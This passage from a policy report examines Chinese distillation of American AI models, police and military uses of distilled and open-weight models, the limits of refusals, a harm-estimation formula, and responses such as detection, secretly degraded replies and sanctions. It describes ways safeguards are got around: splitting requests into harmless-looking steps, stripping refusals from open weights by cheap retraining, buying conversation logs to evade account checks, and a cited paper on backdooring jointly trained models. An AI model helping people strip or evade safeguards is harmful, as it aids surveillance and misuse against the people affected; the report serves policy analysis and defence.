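The article also says that another institute in the same state-owned group has built tools for intelligence collection, malware detection and tracing cyberattacks. However, the paper it cites is a survey of how language models could be used to analyze cyber threats, so the institute may have been describing other people's tools. The article describes another paper as an attempt to hide distillation attacks, but that paper's title is about planting a backdoor in a model that many participants train together. "Distillation" has several technical uses, so the number of papers that mention it doesn't show how many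 researchers copied an American model.

But the public papers probably understate what Chinese researchers can now do. Jamestown notes that Chinese journals take one or two years to publish, so the papers mostly describe work with models from 2023 and 2024, and agencies have good reason to keep their best systems secret.

### The same route into the military

Military researchers have used American models in a similar way. Reuters describes a paper from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) about software that summarises computer code. The researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code and trained a Chinese model on them. That model could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters calls Unit 96941 an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Jamestown thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which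 operates China's missiles.

Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police on another such project. The team had OpenAI's InstructGPT generate eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and used the results to improve its own model. The project is relevant to surveillance because the Armed Police deals with internal security, but Jamestown describes no monitoring system that used the model.

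Other military papers in the Reuters review are about smaller image models for drones and naval exercises. As with the street cameras, the researchers distilled a model so that it would run on limited hardware, and Reuters does not name an American model as the teacher.

Purchasing records are better evidence than papers because they show that someone is willing to pay. Jamestown's 2025 study found dozens of military procurement documents in six months with explicit requests for tools based on DeepSeek, a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest suppliers, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells AI hardware to the PLA, so a contract connected with DeepSeek may be mainly for the computers it runs on.

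CNAS says that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek. This resembles the police operations OpenAI found, in which officials or their contractors run an open-weight model on their own equipment.

The military literature isn't always a reliable guide to what the models can do. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the two are the same size, but according to Jamestown, experts at a PLA academy consider V3 more compact and therefore better suited to small autonomous vehicles. The same experts warn that V3 sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, so at least some of them are not merely promoting it.

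### Company ties are weaker evidence

SCSP distinguishes DeepSeek and Qwen, which have documented state use, from MiniMax and Moonshot, which have only indirect ties to the state. An investor or business partner with government links could make it easier for an agency to obtain a company's models, but such ties aren't evidence that any agency uses them. Agencies can also download open-weight models without such ties.

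The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts a foreign organisation's access to American technology. The listing may reflect a real security concern, but it doesn't show that a surveillance system runs on one of Zhipu's models.

DeepSeek's models have the best-documented use by police, but DeepSeek made the fewest of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic has reported. Anthropic's February and June accusations cover about 45 million exchanges by four companies. DeepSeek made 0.3% of them, while MiniMax and Moonshot together made 36%. Alibaba made most of the exchanges, and its Qwen models also have documented state uses, so the evidence of distillation and the evidence of state use overlap most for Alibaba.

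DeepSeek may have made many more exchanges that Anthropic missed, or relied more on other American models. Even so, citing the total number of exchanges alongside police use of DeepSeek would greatly overstate the connection between the two.

### From American models to Chinese teachers

An American model could have contributed indirectly to a police tool whose own model was distilled from a Chinese one. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has gained an ability through distillation, others can freely distil it from that developer's model.

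To show that distillation aided police surveillance, an investigator would have to identify which version of the Chinese model the police system uses, show that its developer trained that version on American outputs, and show that those outputs improved an ability the police use. SCSP diagrams a similar route, from a disguised request to an American company to state use in China, but labels the diagram "not a traced chain for every model".

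The second step has the most official support. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1 and V3 and that Alibaba used it to improve the Qwen family. Outputs from Chinese models that name an American company as their maker add little evidence of distillation, because training on ordinary web text can also produce them.

Watermarks could provide better evidence. A developer can make a model favour certain words in a hidden statistical pattern, and a student model trained on enough of that text may reproduce the pattern. According to Jamestown, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, but did not identify the models or the test. That same month, Moonshot denied building Kimi K3 through distillation and credited the model to its own innovations.

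The dates weaken the link between distillation and the models that OpenAI's banned user named. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. The agencies say that the accused companies have extracted text from American models since "at least late 2024". The extraction may have started earlier, but this doesn't show that distillation contributed to Qwen2.5. Of the models on the agencies' list, DeepSeek's original R1 could have learned only from the GPT-4 generation. A police force that has since moved to newer versions might have benefited more from distillation.

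The last step, from distilled skills to surveillance, is the hardest to show. Most of the reported campaigns concentrated on programming, reasoning and tool use, which could help an engineer build a monitoring system or help an AI agent search several databases. According to the agencies, DeepSeek also sought help with writing and question answering, which are closer to police office work. But a Chinese model probably learned to read Chinese social media mainly from the Chinese text in its pre-training, and a face-recognition model doesn't depend on Claude's text output.

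### DeepSeek's political questions

Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Of the reported requests, this comes closest to political control. Anthropic doesn't say how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of this kind.

DeepSeek had a practical reason to want this material. A model trained on an American model's ordinary answers may also learn to discuss subjects that Chinese developers are supposed to avoid, so the developer has to teach the censorship separately.

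An experiment in distilling a Chinese model suggests that censorship is easily lost in the process. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes how CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a student model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. A DeepSeek model's output had denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The student's output stated that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

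CTGT had designed the student for financial work. If few of the collected answers concerned Chinese politics, the censorship would have dropped out of the training data, as refusals do. This was one company's test, and the company sells distilled models, though it doesn't use Chinese models in them.

Software must recognise a sensitive message before it can block the message or report the sender, so examples that teach a chatbot which questions to avoid could help with both censorship and surveillance. But Anthropic's account doesn't suggest that DeepSeek used such examples to monitor anyone.

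### What happened when monitors asked ChatGPT for help

OpenAI's reports on users it banned give some idea of how much an American company's safeguards hinder people who build monitoring tools. Besides the provincial operation, the company described cases in *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) and *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

| Date of report | What the users wanted | What ChatGPT provided | What the users ran instead |
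|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Sales pitches and code repairs for a tool that finds calls to protest on foreign social media | Help with both | The code most often named Meta's Llama 3.1 8B |
| October 2025 | Publicity and project plans for a social media "probe" | Not stated | Unknown |
| October 2025 | A proposal to compare travel bookings with police records on Uyghurs | Not stated | Unknown |
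| February 2026 | A plan to discredit a Japanese politician, and edits to reports on operations against critics | Edits, but not the plan | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, according to the user |
| June 2026 | A concept for a system that tracks "key persons" online | General advice on storing data, but not on collecting it | Unknown |

The 2025 protest-monitoring tool is an especially difficult case for the argument about distillation. Its operators claimed that it could read posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. They used ChatGPT to proofread claims that the tool's findings had gone to Chinese embassies, and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI couldn't verify the claims and doesn't know whether anyone deployed the code.

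The model named most often in the code was an American one, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the operators could download the model without a false account or a distillation campaign. It is small enough to run on a good home computer. If a model that small was adequate for sorting posts, the operators had little need for a copy of a frontier model.

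ChatGPT did refuse outright when the user asked in mid-October 2025 for a plan to attack the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The plan was to involve negative comments, complaints from fake email accounts and accusations of far-right sympathies. By the end of the month, the user was asking ChatGPT to polish a report on the operation, which had gone ahead without its help and broadly followed the original plan.

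This was an influence operation rather than surveillance, but it shows how little one refusal may achieve against an organisation with staff and other software. The operation was not very effective. Many of the posts OpenAI found had no engagement, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four views at one check. The refusal may have made the campaign slower or worse, but OpenAI cannot measure that.

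The other users mostly wanted help with planning and documents, not with the monitoring itself. The proposal about Uyghurs described a system that would warn police when people it classed as high-risk were travelling. The user asked ChatGPT to help with the proposal but not to build the system. ChatGPT returned only public information in response to two requests about critics, including one about the funding behind an X account.

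A ban ends a user's access to ChatGPT, but it can't stop a tool that runs elsewhere. OpenAI also sees only the people who use its service, so an agency that ran DeepSeek from the start would never appear in its records. In the October report, OpenAI describes the users as individuals and doesn't treat their activity as evidence that institutions had adopted its models.

### What copied refusals could have prevented

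A model with all of Claude's refusals would still perform most monitoring tasks, because "translate these posts", "list the people and places they mention" and "sort these complaints by how angry the writers are" are ordinary requests. Companies make them about customer reviews, and journalists make them about leaked documents. They become repressive because of who is asking and what happens to the people named, and an officer does not need to tell the model either.

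A model with safeguards can refuse a request that openly describes persecution, such as drawing up a list of dissidents to arrest. It can also withhold part of an answer, as ChatGPT did when it gave advice on storing data but not on collecting it. A user who is refused can split the job into smaller steps that look harmless. A model that refused all those steps would be of little use to anyone who works with text.

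The classifier from the North University of China shows the limits of refusals. Claude 3 Haiku produced the training data even with its normal safeguards in place. Content moderation is a standard task, and social media companies routinely use classifiers to find spam and threats. The student model presumably outputs only a category for each post, so it would have no way to refuse, however much of Claude's caution the training text contained. A street camera's face-recognition model has no way to refuse either.

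American companies therefore rely heavily on rules about customers. Jamestown notes that OpenAI's policies prohibit national security and intelligence uses without the company's approval. Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't provide commercial access to Claude in China or to companies that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. These measures can keep some agencies from using the American models, or at least make access harder. But they depend on accounts and logs, so a student model would lack them even if it had learned all of the original model's refusals.

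A state that holds a model's weights can run it without an account that the developer could suspend. If the model's refusals got in the way, the state's engineers could remove them with further training. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. That may be an obstacle for a lone user with no technical skill, but a ministry that can profile a whole population could do it easily.

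Safeguards could still hinder users with less technical skill. A small contractor or a local police office without engineers might give up on a monitoring tool if the model kept refusing. More probably it would choose another model, as the operators of the protest-monitoring tool seem to have done with Llama. Switching would become difficult only if nearly all the capable models that anyone can download also refused.

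Anthropic's warning about "unprotected capabilities" in surveillance systems is therefore more convincing about what the models can do than about the difference safeguards would make. In biology, a safeguard can keep a dangerous answer from a person who has no other expert to ask. A security ministry already has the messages, the officers and the computers, and a distilled model could make its work faster and more accurate. How much of that improvement it would have had without distillation is a separate question.

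Even a closed Chinese model with strict filters and account checks would not solve the surveillance problem. The provider would decide which customers to turn away, and a company in Hangzhou or Beijing is unlikely to turn away its own country's police.

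## How much of the danger is due to distillation?

Distillation adds to a danger only if surveillance agencies and would-be attackers would otherwise have weaker tools, or get the same tools later. Nobody has measured that difference. The difference is probably small for written biology advice and routine monitoring, because other models and tools already offer much of the same help. It could be larger for abilities that take a lot of computing power to develop.

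### What people would have had instead

The accused developers would still have built capable models without American outputs. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, credits Chinese laboratories with advances in design and training that are now standard in the industry. DeepSeek, for example, popularised the large-scale use in open models of "mixture of experts", a design in which only the most relevant parts of a model work on each token. A developer can't copy that sort of engineering from Claude's answers about programming.

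Developers could also replace the teacher's text. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* notes that American companies pay experts in subjects such as mathematics and medicine to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts who could do the same, but hiring them is slower and much more expensive than querying a model. A developer can also have its own model attempt each problem many times, then train it on the correct attempts. CNAS replies that China's expert data industry is relatively underdeveloped, so Chinese developers may have depended on American models instead. If so, losing access would set them back until they built another supply.

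Attackers and police contractors can use American open-weight models instead of Chinese ones. The operators of the protest-monitoring tool that OpenAI found used Meta's Llama, and Reflection AI's Beam did as well as the best Chinese models on a test about dangerous pathogens. Anyone who downloads an American open-weight model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

However, some of these American models depend partly on Chinese ones. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. If some of Kimi K2.5's ability comes from Claude, American open models would also be slightly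 weaker without distillation attacks.

Surveillance agencies also had cameras, databases and prediction software long before they had language models. And some people misuse American services directly. The resellers that supply distillers probably make this easier, since Anthropic found one network mixing distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A police contractor could presumably buy the same access. But an agency that downloads a model doesn't need an account that the American company might notice and ban, and it doesn't have to send secret files abroad, which it may not want to do.

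Theft is another route. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) lists a hacker who took technical information from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google employee convicted of stealing secrets about AI chips, and a 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, warns that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw attention away from these threats.

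### A simple model of the added harm

Four quantities determine how much harm distillation adds:

added harm = months brought forward × harmful attempts per month × added chance of success × damage per success

The danger due to distillation depends partly on how many months sooner it gives people an ability. Only attempts made during those months count, because people would have had the ability afterwards anyway. The added chance of success is the chance with the student model minus the chance with the best alternative available at the time.

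Suppose that distillation makes a model that can help with biological weapons available four months earlier. Suppose also that a group attempts an attack every two months, the model raises its chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. All these figures are invented. There would be two attempts in those four months, and the model would add about a 1 in 500 chance of a successful attack. Multiplying that by 100,000 gives an expected 200 extra deaths, although by far the most likely number is zero.

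For surveillance, suppose police use a model to run a million checks a month on people's messages. With the model, each check is one percentage point more likely to lead them to a critic, whom they detain for two days on average. Over four months, that adds 40,000 detentions and 80,000 days in custody. The harm here is almost certain to happen, and it consists of many small injuries rather than one enormous one.

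The table shows what happens to each total when one input moves across an invented range and the others stay the same.

| Input | Biological attack: value and range | Expected deaths | Surveillance: value and range | Days in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months brought forward | 4 (1 to 12) | 50 to 600 | 4 (1 to 12) | 20,000 to 240,000 |
| Attempts per month | 0.5 (0.1 to 2) | 40 to 800 | 1 million (10,000 to 10 million) | 800 to 800,000 |
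| Added chance, in percentage points | 0.1 (0.01 to 1) | 20 to 2,000 | 1 (0.2 to 3) | 16,000 to 240,000 |
| Damage per success | 100,000 deaths (100 to 10 million) | 0.2 to 20,000 | 2 days (0.5 to 10) | 20,000 to 400,000 |

Doubling any input doubles the total, so the input with the widest range of plausible values adds the most uncertainty. For the biological attack, that is the damage per success, followed by the added chance of success, and for surveillance it is the number of checks. Knowing more precisely how many months distillation saves would also narrow both estimates, but by much less.

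Distillation can add less harm if attackers already have a good alternative, even though the distilled model is just as dangerous. If an American open-weight model already gave the attackers a 0.19% chance of success, the distilled model would add only 0.01 percentage points, and the expected deaths due to distillation would fall from 200 to 20.

The formula also doesn't separate the effect of missing safeguards from the effect of greater ability. Separating them would require comparing the student with an equally capable model that had good safeguards. Those safeguards might remove much of the added chance of success in the biological case, at least if the developer kept the weights private, but they would remove very little of it in the surveillance case.

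The months may matter more than the formula suggests if defenders would have used them. For instance, four extra months to improve the screening of DNA orders could prevent some attacks long afterwards. Developers can also repeat distillation with each new American model, so every dangerous ability needs its own calculation.

### The case that distillation matters

The best argument for taking distillation seriously is that it weakens American limits on chip exports, because American data centres do some of the computing that produces a Chinese model's training data. The limits are meant to preserve a large American lead in computing power. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74% and China's at 14%. Luong's figures for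 the largest training runs of 2025 show a similar gap, with xAI's Grok 4 using about 33 times as much computation as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

CNAS argues that the gains then build on each other. A model fine-tuned on good examples can solve more of the problems it is given in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder ones, and the developer can use the results to train the next model. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, adds that this matters more as AI takes over more AI research, since a better model puts its developer in a better position to build the next one. MiniMax says that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

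A model distilled from Claude can also be used to train other models, so a count of exchanges with Claude may understate how many developers benefited. Just Security calls this a "distillation cascade", but the research it cites describes abilities spreading through open-weight releases and published design techniques. Chinese developers largely worked out those techniques themselves, so part of this spread would happen even without outputs from American models.

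American officials take the strongest view of distillation's importance. In the September advisory, as CyberScoop quotes it, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Mahmood testified to a House committee in April that Chinese companies use distillation to create near-frontier models "without costly innovation".

None of them estimates how many months distillation saves. In the passage quoted in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, the agencies refer to "significantly shorter" development timelines but give no figure. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, which already reflects any time saved by distillation. If, for example, Chinese developers would have been ten months behind without distillation, it has saved them three.

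The time a developer gains from distillation depends heavily on how much computation it saves. As a rough illustration with invented figures, if a developer's effective computing power doubles every six months, cutting the computation needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds saves 1.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months. Cutting it by only a sixth saves about a month and a half. Epoch AI's tentative estimate of the saving would support the longer period.

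### The case that the threat is overstated

Toner disagrees with the agencies, telling the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American companies so closely. It can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it can't produce a whole model.

Both sides could be partly right, because a method can be central to a company's strategy and still be replaceable. If most of a developer's fine-tuning data came from Claude, distillation would be central to its strategy. But if the developer could have bought or generated similar data within three months, distillation would have saved it at most three months. The added harm depends on how well the companies could do without distillation, and the agencies' evidence is mostly about how much they use it.

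*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* gives a technical reason to expect a modest effect. Getting a model to its first successes is rarely the main obstacle in reinforcement learning. It is harder to build varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on and to grade its attempts reliably, and developers have to solve these problems themselves. CNAS would reply that a strong American model can help write the tasks and grade the attempts. Anthropic reported such uses, but the best-documented grading requests came from DeepSeek, which made few exchanges in total.

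Sokhansanj cites the same small total and points out that DeepSeek's models are nevertheless among the most powerful in China. The argument is weakened by the possibility that DeepSeek also distilled models other than Claude.

A shortage of data is another explanation for the campaigns, but it can't be the whole one. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the investor and writer Kevin Xu observes that the three companies Anthropic first accused were all independent laboratories, which struggle to get good data. A laboratory inside a large internet company should have less need to distil, yet Anthropic later made its largest accusation against Alibaba, one of the biggest internet companies in China.

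According to *The distillation panic*, Xu has also suggested that distillation may help keep Chinese companies behind. If they rely on copying, they may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, and cutting them off could force them to learn. In the formula, distillation would then bring some abilities forward but delay later ones. This is possible, but Chinese developers still seem to be learning, since they already publish original work on model design and reinforcement learning.

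Chinese institutions also say that the threat is exaggerated. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) credits Chinese progress to domestic data and to inventions such as DeepSeek's methods for processing long texts with less computation. The paper overstates its case in places. It lists mixture of experts among the Chinese innovations, although Luong notes that DeepSeek popularised the design in open models but did not introduce it. It also cites the coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, as an example of Americans distilling Chinese models. That isn't distillation, because Cursor started from weights that Moonshot had published.

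CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* describes a July statement in which China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, which fits awkwardly with its claim in the same statement that distillation is widespread in both countries. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress competition. American companies and the Chinese companies the ministry is defending both have a commercial interest in this dispute, but those interests are not evidence of how many months distillation saves.

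Chip limits offer some indirect evidence of how much distillation matters. Lawfare treats the long delay of DeepSeek's V4 as a sign that these limits are already slowing Chinese development. If DeepSeek was distilling American models throughout that period, as the agencies say, distillation was not enough to make up for the missing chips. Lambert thinks restricting chip sales would have a far greater effect than trying to stop distillation.

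### How distillation spread into industry

The broadest public evidence on who distils American models comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published by The Straits Times in November 2026, reports that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Chinese companies have developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

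The projects that Reuters describes in detail are fairly small, and most used older American models:

| Paper | Who wrote it | American teacher | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | OpenAI's o1, with GPT-4o mini as translator | Turned about 5,000 answers into 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Generated and scored material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models |
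| February 2026 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company | GPT-4o | Generated plans for AI agents working together on programming, to train a smaller model to organise them |

The o1 data set was about 1% the size of the one DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. GPT-4o was 21 months old when the Meituan paper appeared. Projects like these can do little to make frontier abilities available sooner, though companies have good reason not to publish their most valuable work.

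Distillation attacks do make existing abilities cheaper. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use from one expensive query. A developer pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question, keeps the answer and trains a local model on it. For surveillance, cheap local models could matter more than a few months' head start, because they would let police run many more checks. But police could get the same saving by distilling a Chinese model, as most of the public-security researchers in Jamestown's review seem to have done.

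China's government encourages distillation in general. In January, eight agencies published a policy package for AI in manufacturing that includes support for distillation, but the government documents that Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models. One of Reuters' sources said that Chinese developers have recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. This suggests that some of them collect outputs from American models.

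Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents don't settle this, because they show that many organisations distil but not how well they would have done without it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

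### National security harm and commercial loss

Commercial losses and national security harms can occur separately. American AI companies lose money when customers leave for a cheaper rival. The national security harm falls on the people whom an attacker kills or a police force detains, or on a country whose military faces a stronger opponent. Moonshot could take customers from Anthropic even if it gave Kimi K3 perfect safeguards. If a police force used a distilled model only on its own computers, Anthropic might lose no sales.

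Officials often move between arguments about security and arguments about competition, and these two statements are mainly about competition. In the September advisory, officials complain that Chinese companies close the technology gap without paying for research and computing, according to Intelligence Community News. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, warned of campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", Help Net Security reports.

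Kratsios's April memorandum accused foreign developers of both exploiting American innovation and stripping out protections. According to Axios, the protections he mentioned were unspecified "security protocols" and those that keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The second kind concerns political bias, and a model that failed that standard badly could still refuse to help with a biological weapon.

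Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did the same in July, when he wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to intellectual-property theft. The offence he described was commercial, but the Entity List is meant to restrict foreign organisations that threaten American security or foreign policy.

Outside government, IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* lists a weaker American technological advantage, weaker incentives to invest and less effective export controls as consequences of distillation. These harms are different from a terrorist getting help from a model without safeguards. Just Security separates the issues more clearly, basing the case for government action on keeping American capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems rather than on whether the companies gathered their own training data innocently. It also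 argues, however, that distillation undermines the income that funds American developers' research.

That argument does connect commerce with security, because companies that lose income to cheap copies may invest less, and the United States could then lose a lead that has military value. But good safeguards on the copies would not prevent this. A Chinese model that refused every question about pathogens would take just as many customers and narrow the lead just as much, so lost sales and a shrinking lead are not evidence that distillation has made a biological attack more likely.

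## Which responses address the missing safeguards?

Most American responses so far try to stop distillation. They can delay or somewhat weaken a Chinese model, but they don't give it any safeguards. Removing dangerous material from training data and screening DNA orders address biological misuse more directly, because they work regardless of who trained the model. Very few of these measures would restrain a state that uses AI to watch its own people.

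| Response | What it changes | Biological misuse | State surveillance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks, detection, shared warnings | Access to the teacher | Some delay | Little effect | Honest customers flagged by mistake |
| Secretly altered replies | Quality of the copied text | Some delay | Little effect | Worse answers for honest customers |
| Sanctions, including H.R. 8283 | The reward for copying | Little effect | Little effect | Chinese retaliation |
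| Chip rule | Computing power for training | Delay | Some delay | Lost sales; faster Chinese chip development |
| Tests before release | The decision to publish | Helps if the developer acts on the results | None | Slower releases |
| Filtered training data | What the model knows | Helps | None | Less useful for legitimate biology |
| Refusals that resist retraining | Effort needed to misuse the model | Weak so far | None | Extra training |
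| DNA-order screening | Access to materials | Helps against any model | None | Checks on every order |

### Finding and blocking distillers

CNAS lists four kinds of evidence a provider can use to detect distillation: what the prompts ask for, who holds the account, where the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. Each can have an innocent explanation. A school that marks essays with Claude also sends thousands of similar prompts, and many businesses run software day and night. Providers therefore look for combinations of signs and the same pattern across many accounts.

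Once a provider finds a distiller, it can ban the accounts or make its models' replies less useful for training. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has done both, and that its models now summarise their reasoning. In the September advisory, the US agencies also recommend stricter identity checks and closer attention to single subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large company, according to Help Net Security.

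Some evidence suggests that these defences work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November, cites people familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot who say the defences have slowed both companies. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, and one source blames the delay partly on the defences. But Z.AI still hoped to release the model by the end of the year until new chip restrictions disrupted that plan, so the defences may have delayed it by only a month or so. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check how much of the delay had other causes.

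As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models, according to one of Reuters' sources. One company's defences therefore achieve less if its competitors don't have similar ones.

Account checks and bans don't prevent all copying. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models from third-party services. The users in those conversations were legitimate, so there was no reason for account checks to block them, and banning an account afterwards doesn't recover the text. The buyer can't choose the prompts, which probably makes the logs less useful for teaching a model a particular skill.

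Model developers also can't always see how their models are used. When a customer reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon handles the request and, according to CNAS, promises not to share prompts or replies with the developer. Removing that promise would leave ordinary businesses' secrets less protected.

The same is true of stricter detection. Toner told the Senate that many ways of restricting distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity. In an invented example, a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 50,000 honest customers. Asking those customers to confirm who they are would do little damage, but they may move to a competitor if the provider cuts them off.

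Companies could make fewer mistakes by comparing what they observe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to do this by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Toner says company lawyers advise limiting these comparisons because of antitrust law. CNAS also cites uncertainty about the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. Both Toner and CNAS want government guidance. A House bill introduced in October would also have NIST develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

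Toner wants this cooperation to cover other misuse too, which would make it more useful against biological weapons. Companies might then detect someone who was asking several of them about different parts of the same project, but they would not detect anyone who asked a downloaded model instead.

### Altering replies in secret

The most contentious advice from the NSA, CISA and FBI is that providers should "subtly alter" their replies to suspected distillers. Help Net Security lists some options: less detailed reasoning, an inconsistent style, different routes to the same correct answer, or a switch to a weaker model without telling the customer. A distiller who can't tell which replies are good has to pay to check them or risk training on poor material.

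This would probably reduce how much a student model learns but not stop it from learning, since even summaries of a teacher's reasoning improved the student in *The Distillation Game*. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs, but stronger noise makes the answers less accurate for legitimate users too.

Penalizing a customer by mistake does much more harm when done in secret. A customer who loses an account can appeal, but one whose requests quietly go to a weaker model may notice only that the answers have got worse, or may not notice and rely on them. If that customer is a hospital or an engineering firm, the error could harm other people. According to Help Net Security, providers can alter replies to confirmed distillers without notice, but the options for customers who are only suspected also include an unannounced switch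 to a weaker model.

A provider could limit the damage by making only harmless changes, such as varying the style of a correct answer, until it had confirmed its suspicion. These changes would presumably hinder a real distiller less.

The agencies make an exception for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators. They say companies should tell these groups when a model changes. Evaluators can look like distillers because they may also send thousands of similar prompts automatically, and an evaluator who unknowingly tested a weakened model would underestimate what the real one could do. But a company can only inform researchers it knows about. An academic with an ordinary account might get no warning, and a distiller could claim to be a researcher, so companies would need some way to verify who is one.

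None of the alterations would add the missing refusals to the student model. If they worked, they would make the student less capable but just as likely to answer a dangerous question.

### Sanctions and H.R. 8283

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would have the State Department regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of the organisations behind them. According to CNAS, it would also authorise blocking sanctions and require officials to formally decide whether to put those organisations on the Entity List.

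The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 unanimously on 22 April, the last step that CNAS records. The bill will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). H.R. 8283 is not one of them. Its supporters could reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

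The administration can add a company to the Entity List without a new law. Listing DeepSeek would restrict its purchases of American chips, but might not stop an American company from giving it access to a model. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat cloud computing or model access as a controlled item. CNAS thinks the Remote Access Security Act would close this gap. The House has passed the act, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

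Diplomatic concerns have also delayed penalties. In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but by June 2026 the administration had not done so because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to sources cited in the Reuters report *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (The Straits Times, 2026). A Lawfare article in April expressed doubt that the White House's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

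The penalties announced this autumn were for other things:

- In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over trade secrets stolen from Google, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).
- On the same day, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, because using them could send sensitive data to China.
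- On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, on the Entity List. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* gives the stated reason as a risk that restricted chips would reach unauthorised users. Alibaba denies that Apex has ever diverted chips.

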